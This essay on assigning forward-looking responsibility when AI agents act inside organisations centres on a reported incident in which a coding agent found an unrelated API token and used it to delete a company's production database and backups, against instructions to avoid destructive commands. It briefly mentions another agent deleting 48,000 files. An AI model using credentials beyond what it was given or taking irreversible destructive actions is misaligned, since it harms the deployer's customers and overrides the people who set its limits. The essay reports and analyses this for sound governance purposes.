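# Assigning forward-looking responsibility when AI agents act inside organisations

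## What forward-looking responsibility is and why AI agents complicate it

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something happens, or does not happen, in the future. Lawyers and philosophers contrast it with backward-looking responsibility, which is being answerable for something that has already happened, as in blame or legal liability. After a bus crash, for example, the driver may be to blame, while the bus company has a duty to keep future passengers safe, which it also had before the crash.

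The distinction now matters in practice for organisations that give work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out through tools, for instance by editing files or making payments. When an agent does damage, people can argue about fault for months, but they may have only hours to decide who will stop and repair the damage, and not much longer to decide who will prevent a repeat.

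### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live records those businesses relied on. PocketOS was the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations. Its suppliers were Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, the database host.

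Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published the sequence of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential did not match. It searched for another and found an API token in an unrelated file. (An API is the interface through which programs send commands to a service, and a token is a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of permission.) The agent used the token to send Railway a single command, which in nine seconds deleted a storage volume holding both the production data and its backups.

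Two things made this possible. A tool is an operation that the agent software lets the model use, and Cursor gave the model a tool for running commands. A permission is what another system allows the holder of a credential to do, and Railway allowed the holder of this token to delete volumes. Nobody at PocketOS had meant to give the agent that power, which came with a token stored on a disk. Cursor, in its standing instructions, and PocketOS, in its project rules, had both told the agent to avoid destructive commands. But the model only reads such instructions as text along with its task, and they cannot block a command. Crane called them "advisory, not enforcing". Crane also emphasised the agent's "confession", a list of broken rules that it produced when asked to explain itself. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since a language model will write a plausible explanation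 on request whether or not it matches what produced the earlier action.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that every Railway token had blanket powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, but Crane also objected to what a token can do there, and none of those limits would confine a token to domain settings.

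They agree on the other weakness. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

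Recovery took about two days. Crane alerted Railway's leadership on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still had no answer on whether Railway could recover the data. By Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both sides as saying the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was involved. According to Abdelwahab, Railway had kept off-site disaster backups throughout, but the API deletion had made backups look unavailable in its interface.

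It is unclear when Cooper found out. Crane's first post quotes a dismayed reply from Cooper and complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, but Crane later said Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

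### Who was responsible, and in which sense

Crane held the suppliers responsible, while much of the public held Crane responsible. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its headline from one such verdict. The dispute was partly a real disagreement and partly a result of using "responsible" in several senses.

Anything that helped bring about an event is causally responsible for it. The agent is causally responsible for the data loss because its command deleted the volume. So are the people who left the token within the agent's reach and those who ran an API with no delay before deletion, because a change by either group would have saved the data. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply moral responsibility, since even lightning can be causally responsible for a death.

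Role responsibility, a term from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, covers the tasks that come with a position. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates it with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. Before anyone fired, the police had the task of protecting bystanders, relatives and one another. Similarly, PocketOS had the task of looking after the rental firms' records both before and after the deletion, because the firms were its customers, whichever other companies it relied on.

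Blame requires more than a role or a causal link. According to *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023), people are blameworthy only for things within their control, and other conditions, such as being able to foresee the outcome, may also apply. Crane did not know that the token could delete a volume, which weakens the case for blaming Crane for the deletion, but Crane may still have been careless to keep a live credential where an agent could find it. Railway is harder to excuse on grounds of ignorance, since its own documentation described API deletion as permanent.

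Van de Poel and Sand use "liability" to mean an obligation to put something right, by repair or compensation. On some accounts it can hold without blame. In their example, a person having a seizure slaps someone. The person couldn't control the slap, but once the seizure has passed, they should help and perhaps call a doctor. The companies' legal obligations to one another are a separate matter and would depend largely on their contracts. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

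None of these senses says who, on the Saturday morning, had to get the data back.

### The duty to see to it

Van de Poel and Sand define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about, judged before it has done so. They take their account of "seeing to it" from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. The responsible party need not do the work itself, but it must satisfy itself that some process is under way that will produce the outcome, check from time to time that the process still works, and alter or replace it when success no longer looks likely.

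Van de Poel and Sand set two conditions for fairly assigning forward-looking responsibility for an outcome. The responsible party must know at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome, and must be able to monitor that process and intervene so that it succeeds under normal circumstances. Their example is the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for passengers' safety. The director hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and has them inspected. If a storm then causes a fatal accident, the director may still have done everything the responsibility required.

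Goodin also separates a responsibility from a duty in the narrow sense. *The Food Warden* summarises the distinction as one between a duty, which prescribes a defined action, and a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome. People commonly call both duties, but the difference matters when writing them down. An engineer told to replace every access token every month can comply fully and still leave each new token able to delete all the business's data. An engineer told to see to it that no agent can erase customer records has to find out what the tokens allow.

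Forward-looking duties are either remedial or preventive. Remedial duties require a party to respond to a harm already done by stopping it, restoring what people have lost, or helping those affected. They overlap with liability, but a party can have a remedial duty without having caused the harm, for example because no one else can help. Preventive duties concern harm that has not happened yet.

In the PocketOS case, these duties fell to different companies. Railway held the off-site backups, so only it could restore the full data. PocketOS knew the rental firms and their bookings, and had to sort out the newer customers whom the payment system was still billing even though they had no account in the restored database. To prevent similar incidents, Railway could add a delay to its API and PocketOS could clear tokens out of its files. Cursor was best placed to change what its agent does when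 it finds a credential that nobody gave it.

Even if Crane's critics were right and the fault was Crane's alone, hardly any of this would change. Railway would still have been the only company with the backups, and its API would still have needed the delay.

### Gaps in responsibility, and the case against them

The philosophical debate about AI and responsibility began with blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn open a "responsibility gap". *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* sets out the argument. A system that humans programmed does not look like a moral agent, so it cannot be blamed for what it does. But if the system learns so well that its programmers cannot foresee its behaviour, they cannot be blamed either, and no one is a fitting target of blame for the harm it causes.

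Critics have objected to this in several ways. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports Daniel Tigard's objection as a dilemma: either someone can trace the harm to a human, who is then responsible, so there is no gap, or no one can, in which case there is no fitting target for blame and it was a mistake to demand one. Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like companies and other group agents, which can bear responsibility themselves. That would have done little for the rental firms, because the agent that deleted their bookings had no way to restore them.

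*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap reduces to two older problems, collective agency and "many hands". The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who is responsible, even though every contributor is a human whose actions can be understood. The PocketOS case fits this description better than Matthias's. Nobody foresaw the particular command, but people had introduced a stray credential, a token with excessive permissions and deletion without a delay, all of which are familiar hazards. Each company could also truthfully point to a failure by another.

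The philosopher Maximilian Kiener goes further and holds that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. His argument rests on "strict moral answerability", a genuine form of moral responsibility that, like strict liability in law, does not depend on fault. If people can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault for it, then Crane, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway might all owe one to the rental firms. The practical difficulty is then deciding what to do with so many answerable parties. I think this view fits disputes about explanation and apology better than disputes about repair, where four answerable companies may each wait for another to act.

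 Put more plainly, abundance is a good description of who owes an explanation, and a poor guide to who should restore a database.

In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci proposed that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, and concerns blame and legal liability. The moral accountability gap opens when people cannot understand or explain a system's behaviour well enough to account for it to one another. The public accountability gap is the same problem when officials owe citizens an explanation. The active responsibility gap opens when people who design, run or use a system do not recognise their obligations regarding its behaviour, or are unable or unmotivated to meet them. Only this last gap is about forward-looking duties, and it can open when the other three are closed. For example, an organisation might know what its agent did and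 whom to blame, but still have nobody working to prevent a repeat.

### Why duties can survive a gap in blame, and still have no owner

Blaming someone for a deletion requires showing that they had some control over it when it happened, whereas giving them the duty of preventing the next one requires showing only that they can supervise a process that will normally prevent it. Matthias's argument applies to the past deletion. An engineer who could not have predicted an agent's command can still remove the credentials that would make such a command dangerous.

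Because agents are unpredictable, van de Poel and Sand's phrase "under normal circumstances" has to cover, for a deployer, an agent that occasionally takes a destructive step. A process that works only when the agent behaves well therefore does not discharge the duty. If an agent deleting data on its own initiative were exceptional, like a storm, a company could suffer such a loss and still have done its duty. That reading was already doubtful in April 2026, when Abdelwahab described drift between what people ask of an agent and what it does as a general feature of agents. It became harder to defend in September, when Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

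Agents' speed also changes when people have to act. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS. Effective supervision had to come either before, through the choice of tools and permissions, or after, through a delay that left time to undo the command. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

A duty can exist but go undone because no particular person has it. This can happen when a duty is shared. *Research funders’ roles and perceived responsibilities*, a case study of Swedish medical research funders, notes that a collective responsibility for putting research results into practice may become no one's. The problem is worse across companies, because a manager can assign tasks to staff but not to a supplier. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises this problem for automated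 cars, which are made by networks of firms with no clear hierarchy. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had no common manager who could have asked, before April, which of them was checking what an agent could do with a stray token.

An organisation can also give a duty to someone who lacks the means to carry it out. This fails van de Poel and Sand's conditions, and it can turn the person into what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. People sometimes take on a responsibility before they have the control it requires. Van de Poel and Sand describe a resident who decides to make the neighbourhood's traffic safe and runs for the city council to get the necessary powers. They consider this reasonable if the person can realistically expect to gain control, but they doubt that others can impose such a moral responsibility on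 someone who has not accepted it. The person named on an organisation's chart therefore also has to accept the task and either have the powers it needs or be able to get them.

Unassigned duties also make it harder to assign blame. *The Food Warden* notes that blame usually presupposes wrongdoing, and that wrongdoing may consist in failing to fulfil a forward-looking responsibility. If no one at a company had the job of checking what its agents could access, it is hard to say afterwards which individual failed to do it. Some of the gaps in blame that philosophers attribute to learning machines may arise because nobody was given the relevant task.

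## Deciding who must repair a harm

After most accidents, several parties could repair the damage, and somebody has to decide which of them must. Political philosophers have studied this choice mainly for world poverty and climate change, where many countries contribute to a harm and no government has authority over all of them. Courts do have authority over the companies behind an AI agent, but if data is lost, no court will decide that same day who must restore it.

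### Miller's connection theory

The political philosopher David Miller proposed a "connection theory" of remedial responsibility in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) and developed it in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He defines remedial responsibility as a special obligation to put a bad situation right, one that other people do not share equally.

Miller starts from the people who are suffering. Thom Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that at this stage it matters only that leaving them as they are would be morally unacceptable. In a passage Brooks quotes elsewhere, Miller concludes that if so, "we are morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for helping. Iwaki (2024) calls this remedial reasoning in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*. Reparatory reasoning instead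 starts with whoever caused a loss or gained from it, and requires them to compensate the losers in proportion.

To identify who should repair a harm, Miller looks for connections between the people suffering it and those who might help. He lists six, including causal and moral responsibility. Suppose a tenant's washing machine is flooding the flat below. The tenant is causally responsible if running the machine contributed to the flood, even if nobody could have known that the hose would split. Moral responsibility also requires fault, such as continuing to use the machine after seeing the hose cracking.

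Outcome responsibility is harder to define. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) describes it as crediting or debiting a result to someone's agency. A tenant who fitted the hose with ordinary care has done nothing wrong, but the flood still follows from the tenant's choice. If a visitor had stumbled into the machine and torn the hose loose, the flood would not follow from that choice.

A person can have any of the other three connections without having helped cause the harm. A decorator who gets work from the flood is connected through benefit. A neighbour with the key to the stopcock is connected through capacity, the ability to help. Friends and relatives of the person downstairs are connected through community. Miller illustrates community with a missing child. Anyone has a reason to join the search, but the child's parents have a further reason. He applies the idea mainly to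 nations, and Brooks argues that shared membership of a religion or a profession can also count.

Miller uses several connections because each is a plausible reason for picking someone out, and none is present in every case. He also declines to rank them. Brooks quotes him as saying that "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts and that people must rely on their intuitions about which connections matter more. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's 2007 book, reads him as weighing all six equally. That reading is hard to reconcile with Miller's remark, because equal weights would provide an algorithm in which people count the connections and choose the party with the most. Miller seems more likely to mean that no connection has a fixed priority, and that its importance depends on how strong it is in the case at hand.

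### Three simpler rules

A single principle would be easier to apply, and the most familiar is that whoever is at fault should repair the harm. The best-known related principle, "the polluter pays", strictly depends on who caused the damage, not on who was at fault. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, finds it sound in ordinary cases because it discourages pollution and treats people as agents responsible for the effects of what they do. It works less well for old greenhouse gas emissions, because most of the people responsible are dead and their descendants would have to pay.

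Contributions can also be uncertain. Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, asks what people should do when they do not know whether, or how much, they have contributed to a harm, and compares the problem with courts' rules on proof. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributors must always cover the costs of a shared harm.

The beneficiary principle can assign responsibility even when the polluters are dead, since wealth passes down the generations. Iwaki cites Henry Shue's argument that rich countries should carry environmental costs at least to the extent of the unfair advantage they have taken. The standard counterexample is a gain that the beneficiary neither asked for nor did anything wrong to get. If a storm wrecks one hotel and its guests move to another, the second hotel has profited from the disaster but hardly owes the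 first one repairs. The principle also can't assign responsibility for the many accidents that benefit nobody.

Under the capacity principle, the person most able to help should do so, as the strongest swimmer on a beach should rescue a drowning child. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, quotes Miller's objection that "capacity" conflates how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden them. The strongest swimmer may be terrified of the water, while someone almost as strong could make the rescue calmly. Ballivian replies that fear reduces capacity only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed. Ballivian also thinks that two equally good swimmers have equally strong obligations, even if the sea would ruin one swimmer's work clothes.

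A different counterexample seems more damaging. Suppose a weak swimmer pushed the child in and is now watching from the beach. The strongest swimmer should still go in, because ability settles who should attempt the rescue. But ability has little bearing on who should pay for the clothes ruined in the rescue, and it would be unfair to leave that cost with the rescuer.

### Goodin on tasks and vulnerability

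Robert Goodin, whose account of "seeing to it" van de Poel and Sand adopted, ties responsibility to people's jobs. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), he distinguishes blame-responsibility, which is assigned to find fault, from task-responsibility, which is assigned to divide up work. One of his examples is a neglected child who dies. The neighbours saw more of the neglect than the Health Visitor, an official who checks on infants, and were probably better placed to prevent the death. Most people still hold the Health Visitor more responsible, and Goodin explains this by the fact that checking was the Health Visitor's job.

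Goodin says little in these chapters about how to allocate tasks, but ability matters a lot, such as having the right resources or being well placed to notice when something needs doing. Sometimes a task falls to a person because something about them makes it obvious to everyone that they should act, particularly where extra helpers would get in the way. Goodin also allows for backup responsibilities, such as those of godparents, who step in if the parents fail.

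Goodin, a utilitarian, regards special responsibilities as a division of labour. Everyone has a general responsibility to bring about good results, and people assign special responsibilities because doing so produces more good. If the division of labour fails, everyone shares the blame for having set it up badly. On this view, a company could not excuse an unrepaired harm by pointing to a chart that assigned the repair to someone else.

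In an earlier book, *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argued that special duties arise from vulnerability: we owe particular protection to people whose interests depend on what we do, and the duty grows with their dependence. This helps to explain why being able to help can create a duty towards strangers. The rental firms had no dealings with Railway, but once their records were gone they depended heavily on its backups. Plenty of companies could have lent them staff to rebuild the bookings by hand, so they depended little on any one of those companies.

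### Five principles applied to AI development

Two studies apply such principles to AI, but they address how societies should steer its development rather than how a firm should divide duties over an agent it already uses.

In *The future of AI in our hands*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) borrow five principles from climate ethics (effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability) and ask what each implies for individuals, companies and governments.

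If the aim is effectiveness, powerful organisations should take more of the responsibility, because they can achieve more. But Persson and Hedlund point out that a distribution will not work in practice if the people bound by it find it grossly unfair. Equality could mean equal shares of responsibility, but these are not achievable while knowledge, money and power are so unequal. It could also mean distributing responsibility so that the benefits and risks of AI are shared more equally, which probably requires giving more responsibility to groups that now have little say.

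Desert normally depends on what people have done. Because Persson and Hedlund are concerned with the future of AI, they apply it to people who are creating risks or possible benefits, which again points to those who build the technology. They interpret need as vulnerability to AI's effects. In climate ethics, need usually reduces a party's share of the burden. Persson and Hedlund warn against applying this to AI, because people with less responsibility for the technology may also have less influence over it.

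Ability limits all the other principles, since nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. But ability can grow, and Persson and Hedlund argue that if there are good reasons for giving a task to people who cannot yet do it, others may have a duty to help them become able. They also hold that responsibility must come with matching influence. Their example is an association whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the finances but denies it any power over economic activities. This point applies to firms more easily than the rest, and it agrees with van de Poel and Sand's condition that a responsible party must be able to intervene.

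*Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) examines 16 EU documents from 2016 to 2021, ending with the proposal that became the AI Act. Hedlund looked for three grounds for assigning responsibility: contribution to a harm, benefit from the technology, and position, meaning the power or knowledge to act. The European Commission relied openly on position when it wrote that each obligation should go to whoever is best placed to address the risk.

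Hedlund found that the resulting duties could both burden the people who received them and give them more power. A specific requirement, such as keeping data and processes traceable, makes more work for designers. A broad one, such as building ethical values into a system, also gives designers a say in which values to include, possibly to the public's detriment. Hedlund relied on policy documents written before the law took effect, so she could assess what the duties could do but not how designers later used them.

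### The PocketOS case

The entries below apply Miller's connections to the rental firms' loss of their records. Some entries are open to dispute, especially those on fault.

| Connection | PocketOS | Railway | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Left a live token where the agent could find it | Let API deletions take effect at once | Gave the model a tool for running commands | Supplied the model that chose the command |
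| Moral | Perhaps careless with the token, but unaware of its full powers | Knew that API deletion was permanent | Arguable: relied on instructions that could not block a command | Unclear from the published facts |
| Outcome | Chose to use the agent and these suppliers | Chose how its API and tokens worked | Chose what its agent could do | Weaker: others chose the tools and the setting |
| Benefit | None from the deletion; gained from using the agent | None from the deletion; earns money from hosting | None from the deletion; earns money from the agent | None from the deletion; earns money from the model |
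| Capacity | Could help customers rebuild bookings | Could restore the full data | Could not restore data; could change the agent | Could not restore data; could work on the model |
| Community | Direct ties to the rental firms as customers | Indirect tie, through PocketOS | Indirect tie, through PocketOS | Remote tie, through Cursor and PocketOS |

Who must do the urgent work depends mostly on who can do it. Railway had to restore the database, and PocketOS had to keep its customers going in the meantime. Assigning the work to whoever had the most connections to the harm would have been worse. There is a strong case that this was PocketOS, which had direct ties to the victims as well as a causal role, but it could not have restored all the data.

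The community row fits only loosely, because a supplier and its customers are not a community in Miller's sense. PocketOS's tie to the rental firms was its role responsibility for their records. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, observes that such responsibilities are often for outcomes. A ship's captain, for example, must get everyone safely to the destination, not just try to.

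A list of four companies is still too general to act on. In his climate lecture, Miller argues for dividing responsibility in two stages, first among states and then, within each state, among its citizens. He warns that if the duty stays with "human beings collectively", everyone can pass it to someone else. He assigns responsibility to states first because they can coordinate their members, and he lets each state divide its own share out of respect for self-determination. For much the same reasons, responsibility can be divided first among companies and then by each company among its members. Railway needed to know that PocketOS would telephone the rental firms, but not which employee would make the calls.

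### Acting first and paying in the end

Much of the apparent conflict between principles comes from treating two duties as one. There is a duty to act first, by stopping the harm and restoring what people need, and a separate duty to bear the final cost, by paying for that work and any remaining losses. For example, a hospital treats people hurt in a crash without waiting to learn which driver caused it, and someone else may later pay the bill.

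Deciding who should restore lost data requires different evidence than deciding who should pay for the loss. Finding out who holds a backup takes little investigation, and a mistake does little harm, whereas delay may harm the victims a great deal. Deciding who should pay means reconstructing what each party did and knew, which can wait. Separating the two decisions also makes it safer for a company to help, because restoring the data does not mean admitting fault or agreeing to pay.

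The separation partly answers an objection in Brooks's *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that, under Miller's theory, states that are causally and morally responsible for suffering may escape the duty to remedy it. If another party acts first, the culpable party can still owe the cost. But Brooks also points out that no international mechanism would hold such states to account, and a later claim for costs is worth little unless someone can enforce it. Goodin describes a firm that takes its profits early and declares bankruptcy just as the harm begins to appear, leaving the government to clean up. The firm remains fully responsible but has no money left to cover the costs.

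Even when all the responsible parties can pay, their degree of blame may not determine how much each should pay. Goodin imagines ten yachtsmen who are each fully responsible for damage to a jetty that costs $100 to repair. If each paid in full, the owner would collect $1,000. Their responsibility therefore sets only the most that any one of them may have to pay, which is $100. Many ways of dividing the cost are permissible, from one person paying everything to each paying $10. Shares of responsibility can also add up to less than the cost of the damage. Ten hikers might each be one-hundredth responsible for $100 of damage to an embankment, with chance accounting for the rest. Charging them in proportion to their responsibility would raise $10 and leave $90 unpaid.

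Goodin argues that justice does not require splitting the whole cost of a harm in proportion to responsibility. Suppose two poisoners do exactly the same thing, but a gunman happens to shoot one of the victims before the poison works. Under a proportional rule, the poisoner whose victim was shot would bear half the liability of the other for an identical act. Companies may still agree on a proportional split because it is simple.

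Goodin would choose among the permissible arrangements on utilitarian grounds, for example by charging whoever can best afford to pay. Collins, who writes about how states should divide the costs of their duties, proposes a mixed approach in which any cost that wrongdoing does not account for can be assigned on other grounds, such as benefit, association or capacity. At PocketOS, several companies made contributions without which the data would have survived, so the case resembles the jetty more than the embankment. Where blame does not determine who must repair the harm, contracts between the companies may do so.

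### What to do when the connections conflict

A theory with six unranked connections seems to fail when people need it to settle a dispute. The connections point to different companies for the final cost of the PocketOS deletion. Railway knew that API deletions were permanent, PocketOS decided to run the agent, and Anthropic might be the most able to pay, although it had the most distant connection to the rental firms. Each company could argue for the connection that suits it best. Miller sees the same behaviour in climate negotiations, where states choose the principles of justice that serve their interests. He thinks arguing from principle still helps, because no party can expect others to accept "we do nothing, and everybody else does something" as fair.

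Goodin replies that people seldom need exact shares. To know what to do, I need to know only that a task is more mine than yours, not by how much. This works well for deciding who should act first, since it was enough to know that restoring the database was Railway's task. It does not work for dividing costs, which requires knowing how much each party must pay.

Iwaki accepts that it is nearly impossible to measure each party's contribution when many parties act within one complex system. He proposes that the people affected discuss together how to distribute responsibility. They might agree that their part in causing the problem gives them a strong reason to act, and then divide the work by what each can do. He has global poverty and environmental damage in mind, and suggests cross-border democratic forums. A few companies could hold this discussion far more easily, provided they held it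 before an incident, when none of them yet knew which principle would favour it.

Some conflicts will remain, and it is fair to complain that Miller's theory gives no definite answer to them. But the single principles do no better. They give definite answers by leaving out considerations that most people think relevant, and in some cases, such as that of the dead polluters, they make someone responsible who cannot act.

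### Whether capacity penalises the competent

If ability creates duties, people who are good at something get more work. Within a company, the one engineer who understands the database may get every incident involving it. Persson and Hedlund answer that responsibility brings influence as well as burdens. That is a reasonable reply about steering the future of a technology, which many people would like to do, but it is less comforting to an engineer woken at night to restore someone else's data.

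It is better to decide separately who must repair the harm and who should bear the burden of repairing it. The party able to make the repair must do so, but others can owe it payment, time off or help with its other work. The duty to build up other people's abilities also matters here. If only one engineer can restore the database, the company should train a second.

Railway could restore the data because it had kept off-site backups. If keeping backups made a host liable for the whole cost of every deletion, hosts would have a reason to keep fewer of them. Limiting the host's duty to restoring the data removes much of that incentive, though not all, since restoration takes staff time. A preventive duty to maintain backups provides the remaining protection, because a host that had quietly stopped making them could not then escape responsibility by saying it was unable to help.

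## Sharing duties that no single party can carry out alone

Railway could restore PocketOS's data by itself, but some duties require several companies to act together. If hosting companies commonly issue access tokens with broad permissions, and their customers commonly leave those tokens where AI agents can read them, one careful firm can protect itself but cannot change the practice alone. The best-known account of such duties comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who developed it in her work on garment factories.

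### Young's social connection model

In the 1990s, activists in North America and Europe began asking retailers, universities and shoppers to take responsibility for sweatshops, small factories where workers, mostly young women, made clothes for very low pay in dangerous conditions. Many of those they asked found this absurd, since they did not run the factories and had never met the workers. Young (2004), in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, agrees that the demand makes little sense under what she calls the liability model, in which a party is responsible for a harm if its own voluntary action caused it. She includes strict liability in this model because it also assigns responsibility based on a particular past cause.

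Young still applies the liability model where it fits, such as to factory owners who cheat or beat their workers. But an owner can say, with some truth, that competitors will undercut any factory that raises wages. Governments of poor countries say something similar about foreign investors. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005), an early version of a paper published in full in 2006, traces an order from the retailer J.C. Penney through an American importer, a Philippine exporter and a local contractor to small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers, and the firms at the top of such chains often had no legal responsibility for what happened at the bottom.

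Young uses the term structural injustice for cases where many people pursue their own ends, mostly within accepted rules, and together expose a large group to domination or deprivation while others gain. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) retells Young's example of Sandy, a mother who becomes homeless because of rents, deposits and the distance between cheap housing and her job. No landlord has mistreated her, and no law discriminates against her.

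Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to change it. "Contribute" has a looser meaning here than in court. Nobody can trace a shopper's purchase to one worker's unpaid overtime, but the shopper relies on the whole chain of people who bring the shirt to the shop. Young takes this idea from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that people have obligations to those whose activity they take for granted when they act, even if they never think about those people.

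Five features separate Young's model from liability. Finding one party responsible does not clear the others, so convicting a manager who hired thugs to beat workers does not reduce the brands' responsibility. People also have to judge background conditions, such as tax-free export zones, which a court would normally take as given. The model emphasises the future because the harm is still going on, and Young expects two more factories to open for each one that shuts. Each person bears the responsibility personally but only in part, and no one can say exactly which part is theirs. Finally, people can discharge the responsibility only by acting together. The 2004 paper lists discretion over how to act instead of this last feature.

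A shared responsibility need not be an equal one. The 2004 paper suggests that people work out their part from their connection to the injustice, their power and their privilege. In a talk the same year, which Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarises, Young named power, privilege, interest and collective ability as four parameters. She kept them in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011).

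Power is the capacity to influence the process, and activists concentrated on large retailers because retailers have this capacity. Privilege is what people gain from the process. A student who buys cheap shoes has little power but can change habits without hardship. Interest extends responsibility to the victims, since the workers have the most to gain from change and know the factories best. Young notes that monitoring schemes run by employers often fail when they leave workers out. Collective ability belongs to people in groups that can already organise others, such as unions and student societies.

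### How far the model fits organisations that use agents

A company's main advantage over a crowd is that it can assign a task to a particular person. Shoppers, for example, have no common manager, so they can act together only by persuading one another. Suppose a payment agent ignores its spending limit because of a bug in one supplier's software. A manager at that supplier can tell an engineer to fix the bug by Friday. Asking every employee to reflect on their part in the process would waste that advantage.

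Following the philosopher Larry May, Young distinguishes shared responsibility, which each person has, from collective responsibility, which a body such as a corporation can have even when no particular member has it. A firm that runs agents has collective responsibilities and has to turn them into tasks for named people.

But authority to assign tasks doesn't help if the firm assigns the wrong ones. Young describes a clothing retailer whose spokeswoman deflects criticism onto distant subcontractors, whose lawyer checks that the contracts are legal, and whose sales clerk flatters customers. The problem lies in the jobs they were assigned, which all of them do well. A firm could make the same mistake with agents by rewarding the product team for deploying them quickly and having the security team review employees' accounts but not the agents' credentials.

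Organisations can also leave important tasks unassigned. At Young's 2004 talk, a participant from IBM said she knew of no part of the company with a mandate to address injustices in production, and guessed that the people in charge of brand image dealt with them. Young replied that some corporations had ethics offices, but that the pressure to act came mostly from outside.

Young's model fits better when the problem is a practice across an industry. The PocketOS deletion grew out of habits common among developers and hosts, and treating it as a departure from an acceptable norm would leave those habits unaddressed. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* makes a similar case for business generally, arguing that outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms have created "not-quite-arm's-length" relationships, which suit Young's model better than a search for one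 blameworthy act. A company that runs another company's agent on a third company's servers is in this kind of relationship.

Young's four parameters give a rough division of labour for over-broad tokens. Large hosts and the makers of agent software have the power, because changing one default setting affects thousands of customers. Firms that profit from quick and easy set-up have the privilege, and the richer ones are able to give up some of that convenience. Small deployers and their customers have the strongest interest and can report the harm a failure does, although a car rental firm may never have heard of the company that hosts its bookings. Trade associations and standards bodies have the collective ability.

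Like the factory owners, hosts may appeal to competition and say that a company that makes deletion slower will lose customers to one that does not. That is a reason for a common rule, just as labour law protects decent employers from being undercut, but it is a weak excuse for waiting. Young says that no employer can justify sixteen-hour days by pointing to the competition, and Railway extended its deletion delay to the API without waiting for its rivals.

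Most damage by AI agents inside companies lacks the moral urgency of the sweatshop campaign. Young was writing about people whose basic rights were under threat, and she thinks worse injustices justify asking more of distant strangers. A firm that loses its records has suffered a serious loss, but rarely a structural injustice. Companies can still use Young's way of dividing a joint task.

### Whether shared duties let people off

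Young separates these duties from blame partly because people who are accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a complicated process they will usually find someone. The public argument after the PocketOS deletion went much the same way.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, thinks Young goes too far. She argues that if people have a duty to act this year and do nothing, they ought to be at fault next year. On Young's account the failure never counts against them, so they can put the duty off for ever. Lin and Chen list this among the main criticisms of Young's model. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a related complaint, that the model plays down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

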